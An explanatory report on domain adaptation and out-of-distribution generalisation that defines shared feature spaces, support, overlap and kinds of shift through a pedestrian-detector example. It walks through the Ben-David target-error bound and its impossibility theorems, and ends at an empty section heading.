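# Out-of-distribution generalisation and domain adaptation: what each assumes about shared feature spaces

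## What are a domain, a feature space and a support?

Out-of-distribution generalisation and domain adaptation are two areas of machine learning that deal with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) introduces the subject with cases like a self-driving car developed in one city and sold in many, or a drug prescribed to patients who differ from the volunteers in its clinical trial.

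In domain adaptation, developers know the new setting in advance and train on some data from it, usually without the correct answers. Out-of-distribution generalisation means good performance on a distribution that training did not include. It covers domain generalisation, where developers train on one or more known settings and have no data from the new one, and extrapolation, where new inputs fall outside the range that the training data could have covered.

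Papers in both areas often mention a "shared feature space" that connects the old data with the new. The phrase has three meanings, and a method that is sound under one can fail under another. Telling them apart requires definitions of a domain, a feature space and a support.

### Inputs, labels and error

An input is whatever a model receives, and its label is the correct answer. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "not spam". The input space, usually written X, is the set of all inputs the model can receive, and the data format determines it. A distribution over X assigns a probability to each region of X. The source distribution supplies the labelled training data, and the target distribution is the one on which people will use the model.

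Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the source error of a yes/no classifier h as

ε_S(h) = E_{x∼D_S} |h(x) − f_S(x)|

Here D_S is the source distribution of inputs, f_S(x) is the probability that input x has the label 1 ("yes"), and E is the average over inputs drawn from D_S. When each input's label is certain, the formula gives the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. The target error ε_T(h) is the same quantity with the target's distribution D_T and labelling function f_T. Developers can measure and reduce the source error because they have the source labels, but their users will notice the target error.

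### A pedestrian detector and three targets

A company might train a pedestrian detector on images from a car's camera, 90% of them taken by day and 10% at night. Real collections are also mostly daytime images. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) reports 40,219 day images and 7,118 night images (15%) from 31 European cities. Its comparison lists no night images for the four older driving benchmarks.

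The company now wants to use the detector in three new settings. Target A is a fleet that drives mostly after dark, with the same camera on the same streets, so 20% of its images come from daytime and 80% from night. Target B is fog, which could not have appeared in the training data because the company recorded only in clear weather. Target C is a vehicle with a thermal camera, which measures heat instead of visible light and outputs data in a different format.

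Changes of this sort do reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors, trained on the daytime part of EuroCity Persons, on day and night images. It measured the log-average miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms. For Pedestron, a detector built for pedestrians, the rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night. For YOLO, a general-purpose detector, it rose from 15% to 19%. After further training on real night images, Pedestron's night-time miss rate fell to 14%, the same as by day, and YOLO's fell to 16%, so darkness itself does not seem to be the main cause of the rise.

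### Domains and tasks

The most common definition of a domain comes from Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning*. A domain is a pair, D = {X, P(X)}, where X is a feature space and P(X) is a marginal probability distribution, the distribution of inputs regardless of their labels. Their feature space is the input space in the sense above. They define a task as another pair, T = {Y, f(·)}, where Y is the label space, the set of possible labels, and f is a predictive function that assigns labels to inputs. In probabilistic terms, f(x) is P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x.

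Two domains can therefore differ in either component. Pan and Yang give the example of a program that sorts documents and represents each one as a list with one position per word. If the source documents are in English and the target documents are in another language, the positions stand for different words, so the feature spaces differ. If both collections are in English but cover different topics, the feature space is the same and only the probabilities differ. Tasks can also differ, either because one has two classes of document and the other ten, or because the same input has different label probabilities even though the classes match.

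Targets A and B have the same feature space as the source but a different P(X), while target C has a different feature space. Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, call a transfer problem homogeneous when source and target have the same feature space and label space, and heterogeneous otherwise. They consider heterogeneous problems harder because they require reconciling the spaces as well as the distributions.

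Ben-David and colleagues (2010) define a domain differently, as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, used the word for the distribution alone and assumed one labelling rule for both domains. If two teams annotate the same photographs by different rules, they have one domain and two tasks under Pan and Yang's definition, but two domains under the 2010 definition.

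### Three kinds of shift

The probabilities can change in several ways even when the input and label spaces stay the same. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the usual definitions of three of these changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). In Target A, for example, night images become more common, but whether a particular image shows a pedestrian does not depend on how many other images were taken at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses nearly the same example, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

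In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays the same. Suppose the detector only has to label small cut-outs of an image as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and the streets empty during a holiday. Fewer cut-outs then show a pedestrian, but those that do look the same as before. If a blurred cut-out is as likely to arise from a pedestrian as from an empty pavement, the probability that it shows a pedestrian is one half when half of all cut-outs do, and one tenth when only a tenth do. Label shift therefore generally changes P(Y|X), except when the input completely determines the label. Covariate shift holds P(Y|X) fixed, so a correction designed for one kind of shift can do damage under the other.

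In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes. Braun and colleagues annotated cyclists and other riders separately from pedestrians. If annotators in the target domain count a cyclist as a pedestrian, the correct label for the same photograph changes, and no number of unlabelled target photographs would reveal this. Xu's definition also requires P(X) to stay the same, which distinguishes concept shift from label shift.

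Real changes rarely fit one definition neatly. EuroCity Persons has about 0.45 riders per day image and 0.22 per night image, so moving from day to night changes the label proportions too. This is still not label shift, because riders look different at night.

Usage also varies between papers. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes after training, such as a kind of vehicle the model has no label for.

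### Support and overlap

The support of a distribution is the part of the input space where the distribution can produce inputs. Formally, a point x belongs to the support if every open region around x, however small, has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). Overlap between a source and a target distribution means that every region with positive probability under the target also has positive probability under the source.

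A model that predicts an electric car's range from the outdoor temperature has a one-dimensional input space, the set of all temperatures. If the source data come from a mild region where every temperature between 0 and 20 degrees is equally likely, the source's support is the interval from 0 to 20. If the target is a region with temperatures between 15 and 20 degrees, overlap holds because the source covers the whole target, even though the two distributions differ. If the target's temperatures are instead spread evenly from 15 to 35 degrees, the overlap condition fails. The intervals still overlap in the everyday sense, but three quarters of the target's probability lies above 20 degrees, where the source has none.

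The condition also depends on which domain is the source. A source that runs from 0 to 35 covers a target that runs from 0 to 20, but if the two are swapped, the source no longer covers the target.

Where overlap holds, developers can reweight source data to represent target data. Each input's importance weight is its target probability divided by its source probability. At 30 degrees, this would mean dividing by zero. Very low source density also causes problems, so Johansson and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires the source density to be at least some fixed positive number ε everywhere in the target's support.

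A smaller distance between source and target distributions does not imply greater overlap. Johansson and colleagues measured this distance in two one-dimensional examples using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for comparing distributions. The distance was smaller in the example where the source left part of the target uncovered than in the one where it covered the whole target.

An experiment by Xu suggests how much it matters whether the training data cover the target at all. Xu trained the same detector on five sets of 40,000 driving images, each with a different share of night images, and tested each version on night images alone. The score was mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The detector scored 31.8% with no night images in training, 41.9% with 5,000 and 45.5% with 20,000. The first 5,000 night images added about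 ten points, and the next 15,000 added fewer than four. The ten-point gain is probably not noise, but the small differences between neighbouring mixtures may be, because Xu used a single random seed.

The definitions of shift run into difficulty outside the source's support, because probability theory leaves P(Y|X=x) open at inputs that have probability zero. Chen and Xia point out that any labelling rule for the uncovered region is therefore consistent with the source, so the usual measures of concept shift have no definite value there. (Their own measure compares each target input mainly with source inputs close to it.) For target B, we therefore cannot tell from the source data whether the change to fog is covariate shift. People reasonably assume that it is, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, but that assumption relies on knowledge about streets that no one could get from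 clear-weather images alone.

Some definitions of covariate shift, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), require the test inputs to include regions outside the training data. Under the definition that Xu and most others use, covariate shift can occur with overlap, as in target A, or without it.

### Three meanings of "shared feature space"

The weakest meaning of a shared feature space is that source and target have the same input space. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) assumes that source and target samples are vectors of the same length and that both distributions range over the same space. A EuroCity Persons image has 1920 × 1024 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels. The input space contains every combination of those 5.9 million values, and nearly all of them look like static. Day, night and fog images from one camera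 all belong to it because they have the same format.

A much stronger meaning is that the supports overlap. Targets A and B both share the source's input space, but only A's support overlaps with the source's. The source contains day and night images, so it covers everything target A can produce, though in the wrong proportions. It gives fog no probability, so it does not cover target B. "Source and target share a feature space" is therefore true of both targets if it refers to input space but only of A if it refers to support, and the wording doesn't make clear which is meant.

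The remaining meaning is a common representation. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation, before it makes a prediction. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues write this step as a function R from the inputs X to a space Z, and they call Z the feature space. Their experiment adapted a grammatical tagger from financial news to biomedical abstracts, and R reduced the three million yes/no features describing each word to 200 numbers. Pan and Yang's term fits the original space with three million dimensions, while Ben-David and colleagues use it for the space with 200. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) avoids the confusion by calling X the input space and Z the representation space.

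Target C requires this third meaning. A thermal camera records one temperature per pixel, and a detector built for three colour values cannot accept that input directly. Engineers can convert the temperatures into a greyscale or false-colour picture, which *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) describes as the conventional practice. The picture then fits the detector, but such pictures still have zero probability under the source, so the conversion turns target C into a problem like target B. Engineers can instead learn a mapping for thermal data whose output is comparable with that of a colour model. *AnyThermal* (2026) trains a thermal network with guidance from a colour network, using colour and thermal views of the same scenes, and reports that networks trained only on colour images miss cues specific to thermal ones. *SS-DC* (2025) starts from labelled colour images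 and unlabelled infrared ones and learns a function that splits each image's representation into a part common to both cameras and a part specific to one.

| Target | Same input space as the source? | Does the source cover its support? | Common representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% day, 80% night | Yes | Yes | Yes, from any network trained on the source |
| B: fog | Yes | No | Yes, but fog images may land where no source image does |
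| C: thermal camera | No | No | Only if someone builds one |

The entries for A and B in the last column are easy to obtain, because a network maps every input of the right format into the same space Z, including fog and static. A common Z therefore guarantees very little. Methods that rely on a common representation usually also need the source and target distributions to be similar within Z, and the representation to keep the information needed for prediction.

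## Do both problems assume a shared feature space?

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation both usually assume that source and target have the same input space. Neither problem's definition requires overlapping supports, although many methods for solving them do. The problems differ in whether developers have any data from the target. Methods in both areas try to build a common representation, so it isn't part of either problem.

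### The same input space

*A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (Farahani, Voghoei and colleagues, 2020) describes conventional adaptation as a problem where the input and label spaces stay the same and only the probabilities differ. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues) likewise assumes one input space X and one label space Y for domain generalisation, and treats each domain as a distribution over input-label pairs.

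Generalisation needs this assumption more than adaptation does. Its developers finish the model before they have any target data, so the model has to accept whatever format the target uses. For the thermal camera (target C), engineers can train a new mapping if they have thermal images. Otherwise, they can only convert the thermal readings into ordinary pictures and hope the model works on them. Some definitions of adaptation therefore drop the assumption. For example, the 2019 thesis *Learning to see across Domains and Modalities* allows the two domains to differ in their input distributions, their feature spaces or both.

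Whether two domains have the same input space also depends on how developers encode the data. With Pan and Yang's word lists, documents in different languages have different feature spaces. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) mentions a language model that is trained only on English and fails on French queries. That model accepts any text, so French is in its input space but outside the part its training data covered.

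Most work in both areas also assumes the same set of labels. Farahani and colleagues list variants of adaptation that relax this assumption. In partial adaptation, for example, the target has only some of the source's classes, and in open-set adaptation it can have classes that the source lacks.

### The settings written out

Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The error of a classifier h on D is

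ε_D(h) = Pr_{(x,y)∼D}[h(x) ≠ y],

the probability that h gets a random case wrong. For yes/no labels this equals the error that Ben-David and colleagues define. D_S and D_T are now the source and target distributions of inputs together with labels.

| Setting | What developers have | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised domain adaptation | n labelled pairs from D_S and m labelled pairs from D_T, with m usually much smaller than n | Low ε_{D_T}(h) |
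| Unsupervised domain adaptation | n labelled pairs from D_S and m unlabelled inputs from D_T | Low ε_{D_T}(h) |
| Test-time adaptation | A model trained on D_S and, once it is in use, one or a few unlabelled inputs from D_T | Correct labels for those inputs |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled pairs from each of k sources D_1, …, D_k | Low ε_D(h) on new domains D from a family 𝒢 |
| Extrapolation from one source | Labelled pairs from D_S | Correct labels for inputs outside the support of D_S |

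Unsupervised adaptation is the most common version and is normally what "domain adaptation" means without an adjective. Names for the version with target labels vary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) uses "supervised" when both domains have labels, and the 2019 thesis uses "semi-supervised" when the target has only a few labels.

Test-time adaptation needs the least target data. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, point out that the usual adaptation methods rely on the whole target distribution, while in practice developers may have only a handful of target inputs. They study the case of a single target input that lies outside the source's support. Before labelling the input, a test-time method uses it to change the model, for instance by adjusting the weights until the prediction becomes less uncertain. Galstyan and colleagues rule out such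 adjustments in domain generalisation.

For domain generalisation with several sources, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) denotes the training data as L¹, …, L^d, one labelled dataset per domain, and the test domain as d + 1. Unsupervised adaptation adds U^{d+1}, unlabelled data from the test domain. Domain generalisation must also exclude target data from model selection. Developers who train twenty versions and keep the one that scores best on the target have used target data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label such results as "oracle" selection.

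Extrapolation has at least two formal versions. Nzoyem requires the training and test supports to be disjoint. In one of his experiments, a model predicts one air-quality sensor's reading from another's, and is tested only on input readings above a cut-off that separates them from the training data. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a version without probabilities, in which the learner sees the correct label of every input in a finite region and must then label the entire input space without a mistake. They motivate this with models that learn five-digit addition perfectly but often fail on six-digit numbers.

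### One target or many

Adaptation has one target, so the aim is simply to minimise ε_{D_T}(h). Generalisation has many possible targets, and developers must decide how to combine the errors. The strictest choice is the worst case:

min_h max_{D∈𝒢} ε_D(h)

*Domain Adaptation and Generalization on Functional Medical Images* (2022) uses this formula and lets the target be any distribution on X × Y. Read literally, that makes the problem hopeless. For any yes/no classifier, some distribution gives every input the label opposite to the classifier's prediction, so every classifier has a worst-case error of 100% and worst-case error can't be used to choose between them. The formula is useful only when 𝒢 is smaller, and most assumptions in domain generalisation are ways to shrink it.

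Another choice is the average, which requires the source domains and future target domains to come from the same probability distribution over domains, called a meta-distribution. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) describes the result as generalisation on two levels, from sampled inputs to new inputs within a domain and from sampled domains to new domains.

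Suppose the company has two pedestrian detectors, with invented error rates. The first makes errors on 5% of cases at night and 30% in fog, and the second makes errors on 12% in both. The company should use the first if it is adapting to a night-time fleet, and the second if it wants the lowest worst-case error over night and fog. If it wants the lowest average error, it should use the first as long as fog makes up less than 28% of the domains.

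An average error can also hide complete failure on some domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) note in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could come from a classifier that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest. They instead require an error of at most τ on all but a small fraction γ of domains.

Good source performance doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst target domain. In a simulation in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), two classifiers kept their good source performance in every target that the stated assumptions allowed, while a third had a 90% error rate in the worst of those targets.

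Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, avoid assumptions about how domains relate and aim for a weaker guarantee. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that learns from patients at large hospitals and must then work for rural patients. They discard every classifier in a given class whose error exceeds a limit β on any source. On a new target, the model they learn must do about as well as the worst of the remaining classifiers. If the sources are informative, all the remaining classifiers do well and the guarantee is useful. If the sources are all alike and the target is very different, the guarantee is useless, which I think accurately reflects what such data can support.

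They also proved that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data required. It starts to help only when it is nearly large enough to learn from the target alone. The proof does not assume any connection between the domains, so a few target labels may still help in practice, depending on how the target is related to the sources.

### Target data and overlap are separate questions

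Having target data and having a source that covers the target are independent conditions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Source covers the target | Source does not cover the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Model learns from target data** | Unlabelled images from the mostly night-time fleet (target A) | Unlabelled fog images (target B), or a single fog image at test time |
| **Model learns from no target data** | Colored MNIST, where colours and digits combine in new proportions | Six-digit addition after training on five-digit sums |

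The top right cell is adaptation with disjoint supports. The company can collect thousands of unlabelled fog images, which will show what fog looks like, but none of its labelled images contain fog.

Colored MNIST, in the bottom left cell, is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test, so a model that relies on colour will fail even though it has seen both colours on every kind of digit.

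Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured how benchmarks divide between the two columns. They considered features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Diversity shift is their name for the case where such features appear in only one of the two environments, training or test. Correlation shift is the case where the features appear in both but go with the labels differently. With p and q as the training and test densities of a feature z, and S as the set where one of them is zero, they define

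D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

which lies between 0 and 1. They estimated both quantities from the features of a network that had learned to tell the two environments apart. PACS, a benchmark of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, came out as mostly diversity shift, and Colored MNIST as mostly correlation shift.

D_div treats training and test data symmetrically, so it is not quite a test of overlap. If training temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 35 degrees and test temperatures from 0 to 20, the training data cover the whole test range, but D_div is still about 0.21. A high score therefore suggests that the test data may fall outside the training data's support but does not establish it.

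### How authors use the terms

Many authors include overlap in their definitions, but these definitions conflict. A table in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes the target in domain adaptation as shifted but overlapping with the training distribution, and the target in domain generalisation as "entirely unknown". By that description, training on unlabelled fog images would not count as adaptation.

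Kong and colleagues write that reweighting methods for adaptation need the source to cover the target, and that domain generalisation assumes several sources whose supports jointly cover it. They add that most work on out-of-distribution generalisation stays within the source's support. Their account fits some of the theory, such as work that treats every target as a mixture of the sources. It fits the benchmarks less well, since training on photos, paintings and cartoons probably doesn't cover sketches.

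*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) goes further and calls overlapping support a necessary condition for transfer. It argues that a classifier has no basis for its answers where it had no training data, and that a standard bound on target error becomes trivial without overlap. A trivial bound guarantees nothing, but the classifier may still be right. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give an example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red, and then receives a photo where that pixel is yellow, which puts it outside the training support. The training data cannot rule out a network that swaps its answers whenever the pixel changes, but no one seriously expects that to happen.

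The disagreement is partly about where the source and target have to overlap. Aaronson and colleagues drop the requirement that whole inputs overlap, but still require overlap in the features that matter to the prediction. Kong and colleagues similarly require the part of the target input that determines its label to resemble something in the source.

The meaning of "out-of-distribution" varies even more. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies the term whenever the training and test distributions differ at all, so a change from 10% to 80% night images counts, and so does fog. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for classes absent from training, while others include changes of style or context. Yang and colleagues use "domain generalization" for what most others call extrapolation. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in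 *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity can lead people to think they have made general progress when their results hold for only one kind of shift.

This report separates the two problems by whether the learner observes the target during training, as *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) already did. The definitions don't depend on the target's support, and "out-of-distribution generalisation" keeps its broad sense. Developers always know whether they have target data, but for inputs as complex as images they can rarely be sure whether the source covers the target. A definition based on overlap would therefore often leave them unable to say which problem they have.

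## Which assumptions make domain adaptation possible?

Adaptation without target labels can work if two assumptions hold. The source and target inputs must be hard to tell apart with the kind of classifier being trained, and a single classifier of that kind must be able to do well in both domains. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David and colleagues) proved that the two assumptions together limit the target error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that neither is enough alone, even when covariate shift holds.

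### Bounding the target error

Developers want to know ε_T(h), the target error of a classifier h, but without target labels they can measure only its source error ε_S(h). One way to connect the two is to measure how far apart the input distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues start with the total variation distance, which they call the L1 divergence:

d₁ = 2 sup_B |Pr_S(B) − Pr_T(B)|

Here Pr_S(B) and Pr_T(B) are the probabilities that a source input and a target input fall in a region B of the input space, and "sup" means the largest value over all regions. The distance d₁ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if their supports are disjoint. The target error is at most the sum of the source error, d₁ and the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules.

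This bound has two weaknesses. First, nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from samples. Two batches of photographs from the same camera will almost never share an identical image, so the region made up of only the first batch's images contains all of one sample and none of the other. The distance estimated from the samples is therefore at its maximum, even though both batches come from the same distribution. Second, d₁ counts every region, including those that the classifiers in question could never single out.

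Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the regions where two available classifiers disagree. Let H be the class of classifiers that developers choose from, such as all the settings of one neural network. The H-delta-H divergence is

d_HΔH = 2 sup_{h, h′ in H} |Pr_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Pr_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

To compute it, one would measure how often each pair of classifiers in H disagrees on source inputs and on target inputs, then find the pair whose two rates differ most. This requires no labels, because disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on the correct answers.

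The bound also uses a reference classifier h*, the one in H with the lowest sum of source and target error. This sum, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), is called the joint error. The proof has three steps.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_T(h ≠ h*).
2. Both classifiers belong to H, so their disagreement rates in the two domains differ by at most half the divergence. So Pr_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ Pr_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH.
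3. On a source input, h and h* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So Pr_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

Suppose a detector has an error of 4% on the source domain, and the rate at which any two detectors in its class disagree differs by at most 6 percentage points between the source and target domains. Suppose also that the detector in the class with the lowest combined error has errors of 2% on the source and 5% on the target. The first detector's target error is then at most 4 + 6 + (2 + 5) = 17%.

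Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, matches each term to a different failure. A high source error means ordinary training failed. A high divergence means classifiers in H can still tell the domains apart. A high λ means no classifier in H works in both domains, so making the inputs look more alike will not help.

The bound does not assume covariate shift, so the two domains can have somewhat different labelling rules, as long as one classifier approximates both well.

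### Which terms developers can measure

Developers can estimate the source error from held-out source data. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, but they must add a correction for the limited sample:

4 √((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′)

Here m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures how flexible H is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

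The correction can be much larger than the quantity being bounded. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers to decide from 1,600 word and word-pair counts whether a review was positive. These classifiers have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9, while the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues left it out of their experiments and said that their dataset was much too small for meaningful numbers.

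Finding the pair of classifiers with the largest gap is also intractable for linear classifiers. In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as the next section describes.

Developers cannot estimate λ without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible. This is plausible, since a classifier that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight should work for both books and kitchenware. But the assumption is a judgement about language, and they could not have confirmed it from the labelled book reviews or the unlabelled kitchenware reviews.

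### The alternating points

An example from the impossibility paper shows what can go wrong when λ is large. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between target and source, starting with a target point on the left. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point has the label 1. The source and target distributions are each uniform over their own six points. H is the class of threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to everything left of some threshold and 0 to everything else.

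Two threshold classifiers disagree on the points between their thresholds, so the divergence depends on how the two distributions differ on intervals. Because the points alternate, the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one. The largest difference in probability is therefore 1/6, and d_HΔH = 2 × 1/6 = 1/3.

For λ, we can move the threshold from left to right. If it lies to the left of all the points, the classifier always answers 0, which is right on every source point and wrong on every target point, so the errors add up to 0 + 1 = 1. If it lies just past the first target point, they add up to 0 + 5/6 = 5/6. Passing the next source point adds 1/6 and passing the next target point removes it again, so the sum goes back and forth between 1 and 5/6. Hence λ = 5/6. (The paper prints slightly different values for the divergence and λ, but these follow from its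 definitions.)

Training on the source would happily return the classifier that always answers 0, since its source error is 0. The bound on its target error is

0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1

and its actual target error is also 1. The bound is exact here.

With n points per domain instead of six, the divergence is 2/n and λ is 1 − 1/n. A developer with a thousand points per domain would find that thresholds can hardly distinguish the source from the target and that the trained classifier makes no source errors, but the classifier would still get every target point wrong.

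### Why no algorithm can avoid this

The impossibility theorems show that no algorithm can guarantee a low target error by assuming only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small λ, however many labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs it receives. However small the divergence or λ has to be, there are input distributions such that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2, no better than coin flips, with probability at least 1/2.

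The proof for small divergence uses the alternating points, with enough of them to make the divergence as small as required. The source labels are all 0, as before, but the target labels are now either all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both domains, so the labels cannot conflict.

| Classifier that always answers 0 (six points per domain) | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
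|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| λ | 5/6 | 0 |
| Bound on target error | 1 | 1/6 |
| Actual target error | 1 | 0 |

The learner receives the same kind of data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Any classifier it outputs labels each target point correctly under one labelling and incorrectly under the other. Its two target errors therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

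Every sample the learner might receive leads it either to an error of at least 1/2 if the target labels are all 1, or to an error above 1/2 if they are all 0. One of these two groups of samples must have a probability of at least 1/2. If we choose the labelling that goes with that group, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Collecting more data of the same kinds doesn't change the argument. The theorem covers every class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite input space.

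The proof for small λ needs a different arrangement. Source inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 above 0.99. All target inputs lie above 0.99, where they alternate with the source points as before. The target labels are either all 1 or all 0.

- If they are all 1, the classifier that always answers 1 is right on every target input and wrong on only 2% of source inputs, so λ is at most 0.02.
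- If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 is right on every target input and wrong on only the last 1% of source inputs, so λ is at most 0.01.

In either case, then, some classifier works in both domains, but it is a different classifier in each case. Both have low source error, so the learner cannot know which to choose. This time the divergence is nearly at its maximum, because the target puts all its probability where the source puts 1%.

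The pedestrian detector could face the same problem with fog. Two detectors might both work in clear weather but disagree about most fog images. If one of them works well in fog, λ is small, but the company cannot tell which one it is from its unlabelled fog images.

### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that no learner has a guarantee under these assumptions, but they don't measure how often a learner would fail in practice. Alternating labels would be strange in most real data. Ben-David and colleagues knew in 2006 that one could construct a labelling rule that a hypothesis class fits well in the source domain and badly in the target. They expected such cases not to arise in realistic problems with a rich enough class, because the labelling rule is usually about equally simple in both domains.

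The theorems show that covariate shift is a much weaker assumption than it sounds. No two photographs of a street are identical, so the source and target samples share no inputs, and any labels on the two samples would be consistent with covariate shift. The assumption becomes useful only when another assumption connects the labels of different inputs. A small λ can do this, as can the sparsity assumption of Aaronson and colleagues that the label depends on few features.

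Some authors also require the source to cover the target. The impossibility paper argues that its examples would still hold if every uncovered point were given a tiny source probability, because a sample of any given size would then almost certainly miss those points. If the probabilities stay fixed and the samples keep growing, the learner eventually sees labels at those points, and reweighting then works.

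When the source does not cover the target, a shorter impossibility proof is enough. Source data don't determine the labels in an uncovered region, as Chen and Xia noted, so Zhao compares two target problems that differ only in having opposite labels there. In the temperature example, three quarters of the target's probability lies in such a region. For a yes/no question, such as whether the car reaches its advertised range, any learner's errors in that region would add up to 3/4 across the two labellings, so its error would be at least 3/8 under one of them.

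Still, the bound does not require overlap. The supports in the alternating-points example are disjoint, so d₁ is at its maximum of 2, but half the H-delta-H divergence is only 1/6. If the target labels are all 0, the bound guarantees a target error of at most 1/6. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance* claims that a standard bound becomes trivial without overlap, which is true of bounds based on total variation but not of this one.

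Both λ and the divergence depend on which classifiers H contains. If H included every possible labelling of the twelve points, some classifier in it would be right on all of them, and λ would fall from 5/6 to 0. But H would also contain pairs of classifiers that disagree on exactly the six target points, so half the divergence would rise from 1/6 to 1. The bound for the classifier that always outputs 0 is 1 with either choice of H. In general, enlarging H can never raise λ or lower the divergence.

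A model class rich enough to contain a model that does well on both source and target tasks may also be rich enough to make the divergence large. Arguments that dismiss λ because models are powerful overlook this trade-off. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), for example, trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, and uses the bound to justify the approach. It leaves out λ because larger models and more data should eventually produce a model that does well on both kinds of task. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a large divergence.

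For flexible classes, the bound is often vacuous, meaning that it permits any error. In the 2006 tagging experiment, the approximate distance between financial news and biomedical abstracts was 1.796 out of a possible 2 when the tagger used all three million features. Half of that is 0.90, so the bound could not have guaranteed an error much below 90%. The tagger's actual error on the biomedical text was 25.3%, though the comparison is rough because the bound is for yes/no labels and a tagger has many. A small distance didn't ensure a low error either. When Ben-David and colleagues compressed the features at random, the distance fell to 0.223 but the error rose to 56.1%, because the compression also discarded much of the information the tagger needed to fit the source labels.

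The bound can still be useful for comparisons. In the review experiments, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, when the source was books or DVDs. But more distant sources had higher target errors, consistent with the bound, and the curves of predicted and actual error had similar shapes.

### Other losses and tighter bounds

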